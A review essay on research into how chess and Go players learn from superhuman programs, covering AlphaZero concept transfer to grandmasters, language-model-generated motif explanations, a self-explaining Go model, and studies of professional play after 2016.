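In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses in chess and people don't. They tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, and tested the players again afterwards.

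Schut and colleagues searched for these ideas inside AlphaZero's network. In each position, AlphaZero's tree search selects one continuation and rejects others. They looked for a weighted sum of the network's internal signals that is higher, at every step, along the selected continuation than along the rejected ones. The method keeps the weights small, which tends to leave only a few signals in the sum. They call each set of weights a concept.

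Most of these concepts were useless for teaching, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. They first trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and checked whether it then found the right moves in new examples, which eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because signals from human games could reproduce those concepts just as well as signals from AlphaZero's games.

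The grandmasters first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They never saw a map or a description of a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
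| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The share of puzzles solved rose from 25% to 47%. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, the standard error must be at least 0.3 because the results were so uneven, with performance falling by at least one puzzle on each of two concepts while the total rose by eleven. Even then, the gain would be unlikely to be due to chance.

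It is less clear whether the grandmasters learned the particular concepts. Studying AlphaZero's solutions may simply have made them more willing to consider strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, though they think players at this level are less susceptible to it. A second group that studied AlphaZero's continuations from unrelated positions would have helped settle the question.

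Student networks trained on examples of one concept improved more than those trained on random positions, even when tested on random positions. The selected examples may therefore be better teaching material in general, whatever concept they share. That would still be useful to a player, but it is different from learning a new concept.

In one of the puzzles, a continuation can explain something that a saliency map can't. A grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move in front of Black's king, then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. White is then better because the black pawn has moved, and would be lost if it were still on its old square. A player can set up both positions and see the difference. A saliency map of the starting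 position could highlight the pawn, but couldn't show that it needs to move one square.

Schut and colleagues tested their method only on chess. It needs a network, a tree search and a way to compare continuations. Go programs have all three, so a Go version seems feasible.

### Explanations that must work on new boards

Grandmasters have little time for experiments, so *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) proposes testing explanations automatically, without players. Each explanation is a motif, a short computer program that returns true or false for any position. One example is "the player to move is ahead in material". A motif explains why one move is better than another if it tends to be true on the boards that follow the better move and false on those that follow the worse one.

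The chess experiment used 100 positions from master games in which the best move keeps an advantage of about one pawn and an alternative loses it. Stockfish then played several plausible continuations after each move. This gave 12 boards on which the advantage persists, called positives, and 12 that follow the weaker move, called negatives.

The positive and negative boards alone would be easy to tell apart. In one example, Black has a pawn on a certain square in every positive board and no negative one, but that pawn has little to do with who is better. Press and Golubev therefore add eight nearby negatives. They play on from the better move for a while, then replace a later good move with one that loses the advantage. The resulting board looks much like a positive. The black pawn is still on its square, so the motif still matches even though the board is negative.

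A language model proposes motifs from four positive and four negative boards. Each motif is then tested on 24 other boards, made up of eight positives, eight negatives and eight nearby negatives, and its score is the lowest of its accuracies on the three types. A motif that is right on seven positives, all eight negatives and two nearby negatives scores 2/8, or 0.25, while the pawn motif scores zero.

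Simply asking language models for motifs worked badly. Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, averaged 0.031 in chess. Its motif for one position checked only whether each queen stood on a particular square.

Press and Golubev propose BinProp, a method in which the model builds a library of motifs before explaining any move. The model generates one candidate motif at a time, and a program measures how often it is true in 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. Being ahead in material, for instance, is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. A motif enters the library if the two percentages differ by more than one point and the motif doesn't overlap too much with a stronger one. The library is complete after 100 candidates. To explain a move, BinProp selects motifs that both fit the eight visible boards and separate winning from losing positions in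 general.

| Model | Chess, asked directly | Chess, BinProp | Go, asked directly | Go, BinProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.031 | 0.296 | 0.159 | 0.314 |
| Opus 5 | 0.049 | 0.291 | 0.190 | 0.301 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.085 | 0.254 | 0.181 | 0.303 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.051 | 0.233 | 0.141 | 0.299 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.079 | 0.216 | 0.141 | 0.274 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.173 | 0.214 | 0.051 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.062 | 0.205 | 0.245 | 0.300 |
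| Qwen3.5 | 0.102 | 0.174 | 0.109 | 0.264 |

BinProp improved every model's score in both games, although DeepSeek's gain in chess could be due to chance. Part of the advantage comes from having far more information than a model that answers directly, which sees only eight boards. The details of the method seem to matter less, since three of four models did better in shorter runs when they suggested motifs without any feedback. But Qwen's score fell from about 0.18 to 0.02 when the motifs weren't checked against the eight visible boards.

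The scores are low in absolute terms. A rule that answered yes or no at random for each board would get half of each set right on average. Because only the worst of the three sets counts, it would score about 0.35 on average, higher than any result in the table. Each of BinProp's motifs has to be true more often in winning positions, but a sensible motif usually gives the same answer on two similar boards, so it often gets all the nearby negatives wrong and scores zero. The averages show that most motifs can't detect the move that throws the advantage away.

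This also complicates comparisons between motifs. A complicated rule whose answer changes easily from board to board could outscore a simple one without teaching a player more. Press and Golubev have some evidence that the score still tracks chess knowledge. They built simple evaluators from sets of ten motifs, and those built from higher-scoring sets chose the same continuation as Stockfish more often, with a correlation of 0.66.

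### What chess masters preferred

Press and Golubev also asked fifteen titled chess players to compare explanations. Each question showed two positions and two explanations from the same language model, one produced with BinProp and one by direct prompting. The players chose the explanation that better showed why one position was better for White or Black. They didn't know which method had produced which, and the order was random. None of the Go studies that asked players about attributions describes a comparison this careful.

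The players preferred BinProp in 59.9% of 232 answers (95% confidence interval 48.5% to 70.9%), which is compatible with no preference. They chose the explanation with the higher automatic score 60.8% of the time (49.8% to 71.5%). On questions where at least three quarters of the players agreed, they did so 68.4% of the time, and the interval (51.4% to 84.0%) excludes an even split.

Two players who judged the same pair of explanations agreed only 63% of the time, compared with the 50% that guessing would produce. If titled players differ this much about what counts as a good explanation, approval from a few professionals is weak evidence that a Go attribution map is good. The study also measured which explanations players preferred, not whether they learned from them. A player may prefer the more fluent or familiar explanation and still choose the same wrong move next time.

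### The same test in Go

For Go, Press and Golubev used games between players ranked at least seven dan and had KataGo estimate the score. In each test position, the best move keeps a lead of 7.5 to 12.5 points, and the next best is at least 7.5 points worse. The test boards come from 8 to 12 moves after that position. A nearby negative differs from a winning board only in the last move by each side.

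Models that answered directly did better in Go than in chess, averaging 0.15 compared with 0.08, but many of their motifs still described particular points. One of Qwen's required three black stones on a fixed stretch of the board, and one of GLM-5.2's covered only a fixed three-by-three area. BinProp raised the average to 0.28. Its motifs apply anywhere on the board and describe things a Go player would recognise. Kimi-K3's library includes an estimate of territory based on how densely each side's stones stand nearby, and GPT-5.6 Sol's includes a comparison of how many stones each side has in chains with only one or two liberties.

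Press and Golubev also applied BinProp to the most famous move in computer Go, move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's developers put the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000. Eight moves later, three motifs hold that don't hold after any of KataGo's three preferred alternatives. This result is hard to interpret because the libraries are large. Opus 5's Go library has 35 motifs, and if each were equally likely to be true or false on each of the four boards, about two would show this pattern by chance.

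The masters judged only chess explanations, so there is no evidence yet that the Go motifs help players or even appeal to them.

The test also doesn't measure faithfulness, as Press and Golubev state. It uses KataGo only to label boards as good or bad. A motif about chains with few liberties can score well even if KataGo's network never counts liberties, just as a teacher can explain a program's move correctly without knowing how the program found it. That may be enough for a player who wants to improve, but not for a researcher who wants to know why the network rates a position highly.

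Conversely, a faithful attribution can fail this test completely. Suppose a method finds that three white stones contribute strongly to White's advantage. All three will usually still be there ten moves later, whether White has kept the advantage or lost it. As a motif, "these three stones are on the board" is true on nearly every test board, so it scores zero. The motif could pass only if someone restated it as a condition that changes during play, such as whether the three stones still cut off a black group. The attribution doesn't contain that condition, though it might help a player find it.

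### A Go program that explains itself

A language model that plays Go could give its own reasons for its moves. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, trained LoGos, which discusses a position before choosing a move. On 1,000 test positions, LoGos chose one of KataGo's candidate moves 88.6% of the time, slightly more often than a version of KataGo that imitates top human players.

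Strong amateurs then checked 226 of its answers. The move was correct in 218, but only 121 of those had a correct explanation. Another 37 had wrong explanations, and 60 had explanations too ambiguous to judge. Ma and colleagues give the example of an opening move that supposedly establishes "strong positional influence", which is true of many opening moves and gives the player very little information. The amateurs also accepted the explanations for four of the eight wrong moves as correct.

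The last stage of training helps explain the gap. It rewarded LoGos for choosing moves that KataGo rates highly and for estimating the winning rate accurately, but the reward did not depend on whether the explanation was true. A player who reads a fluent explanation next to a strong move can easily assume that the explanation led to the move.

### What players learned without maps

Professional Go players adopted superhuman programs without waiting for explanations of the programs' judgements. Such programs have been freely available since 2017, and according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, serious players everywhere now use them to study and to review their games. The programs mainly show recommended moves, winning rates and likely continuations.

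*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) measured the quality of 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals in games from 2015 to 2019, comparing each move's winning probability with that of the program's best move. Before the first such program came out, the average move was 2.47 percentage points worse than the program's. Afterwards this gap shrank by about 0.76 points on average, and by up to 1.3. Players made fewer errors of ten points or more, and their worst mistakes became smaller. Professionals may not use programs during a game, so they must have learned to play better beforehand.

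Players of all strengths improved, with the weaker professionals gaining most. Younger players improved more than older ones, and the improvement was greatest early in the game. Choi and colleagues point out that the program doesn't explain why a choice is better. In their view, players learn by repeatedly comparing their own choices with the program's and adjusting how they judge positions.

The measure can't fully separate understanding from memory. A professional who memorises the program's usual openings will match its moves more often and so lose fewer percentage points, even without knowing why the moves work. The large early improvement fits memorisation, because the opening is where positions repeat. It also fits Choi and colleagues' account that players have most to learn where the position is most uncertain.

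Other studies point to copying as well. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human moves have matched those of a strong program much more often since 2017, and suggests copying as a possible explanation. In *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), the same research group studied nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. They found that players' choice of standard eight-move patterns changed significantly once such programs were available, and concluded that diversity fell.

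*Computers and chess masters* summarises work by Shin and colleagues on human games, which found that players made more novel moves after the new programs arrived, and that greater novelty was associated with better decisions. This is compatible with games becoming more alike, although the two findings seem to conflict. If most professionals adopt the same new move, it is novel compared with earlier games but makes current games more similar to each other.

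### Games became more complicated

Cerioli and colleagues found another change using the links they calculate between chains and contested areas. They combine all the links in a position into one number, the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, which they call tension. Tension grows when many parts are linked at once. Two parts joined by a link of 0.3 have a tension of 0.3, while three parts all joined to each other by links of 0.3 have a tension of 0.6. They add up the average values of tension over the first 200 moves.

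In professional games, tension was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007. It began to rise around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has stayed high since. Recent professionals have come close to Leela Zero's level. The paper's title, *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, attributes this change to the programs.

The rise started eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, which weakens that claim. Cerioli and colleagues connect the early part of the rise with Crazy Stone and other programs that began to use tree search around 2006. But no program could beat a top professional at that time, so it isn't clear what professionals would have learned from those programs. Anyone who simply compared games from before and after 2016 would credit AlphaGo with a trend that was already under way.

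They also argue that general improvement can't explain the rise, because tension falls as players get stronger. Amateur ranks run from about 18 kyu for beginners up to 9 dan, and beginners' games have the highest tension because they are full of local fights and captures. However, this pattern may not hold among professionals, whose games differ from beginners' games in almost every respect. Professionals could have become both stronger and more willing to leave several fights unresolved.

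Professionals now enter more complicated positions than they used to, but these positions are still harder for them than for programs. In balanced positions, human error rates rise steadily through the late middle game as fights accumulate, while those of tournament programs seem to stay low.

### What the records can't show

Historical records show what changed and when, but several things changed at once. After 2016, professionals could study with strong programs, learn from AlphaGo's published games, and learn from each other. Even a player who never used a program would have faced opponents playing its openings within months. The archives may also cover different tournaments and players in different years.

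The best evidence that the new programs caused players to improve comes from military service. According to *Computers and chess masters*, Shin and colleagues compared Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the programs, with players who did. The players with access improved, while the soldiers showed no significant improvement. This makes it much more likely that the programs were responsible, but it doesn't prove it. Soldiers may also have had less time to practise or fewer strong opponents, and a real improvement in a small group can fail to reach statistical significance.

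None of these studies can show which part of a program's output helped, because players saw the recommended moves, winning rates and continuations together. A professional who replays a continuation often works out the reason for a move without further explanation. The records therefore show that strong players can learn a great deal without attribution maps, but not whether maps would have helped them learn faster, or helped weaker players who can't work out the reasons for themselves.

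No controlled study appears to have tested whether attribution maps help Go players learn. Such a study would need one group that reviews games with moves, winning rates and continuations, and a second that also gets a map. A third group should get maps that highlight nearby but wrong stones, since the chess puzzles suggest that players follow a map whether or not it is right. All three groups would then play or solve new positions without help, preferably some weeks later.
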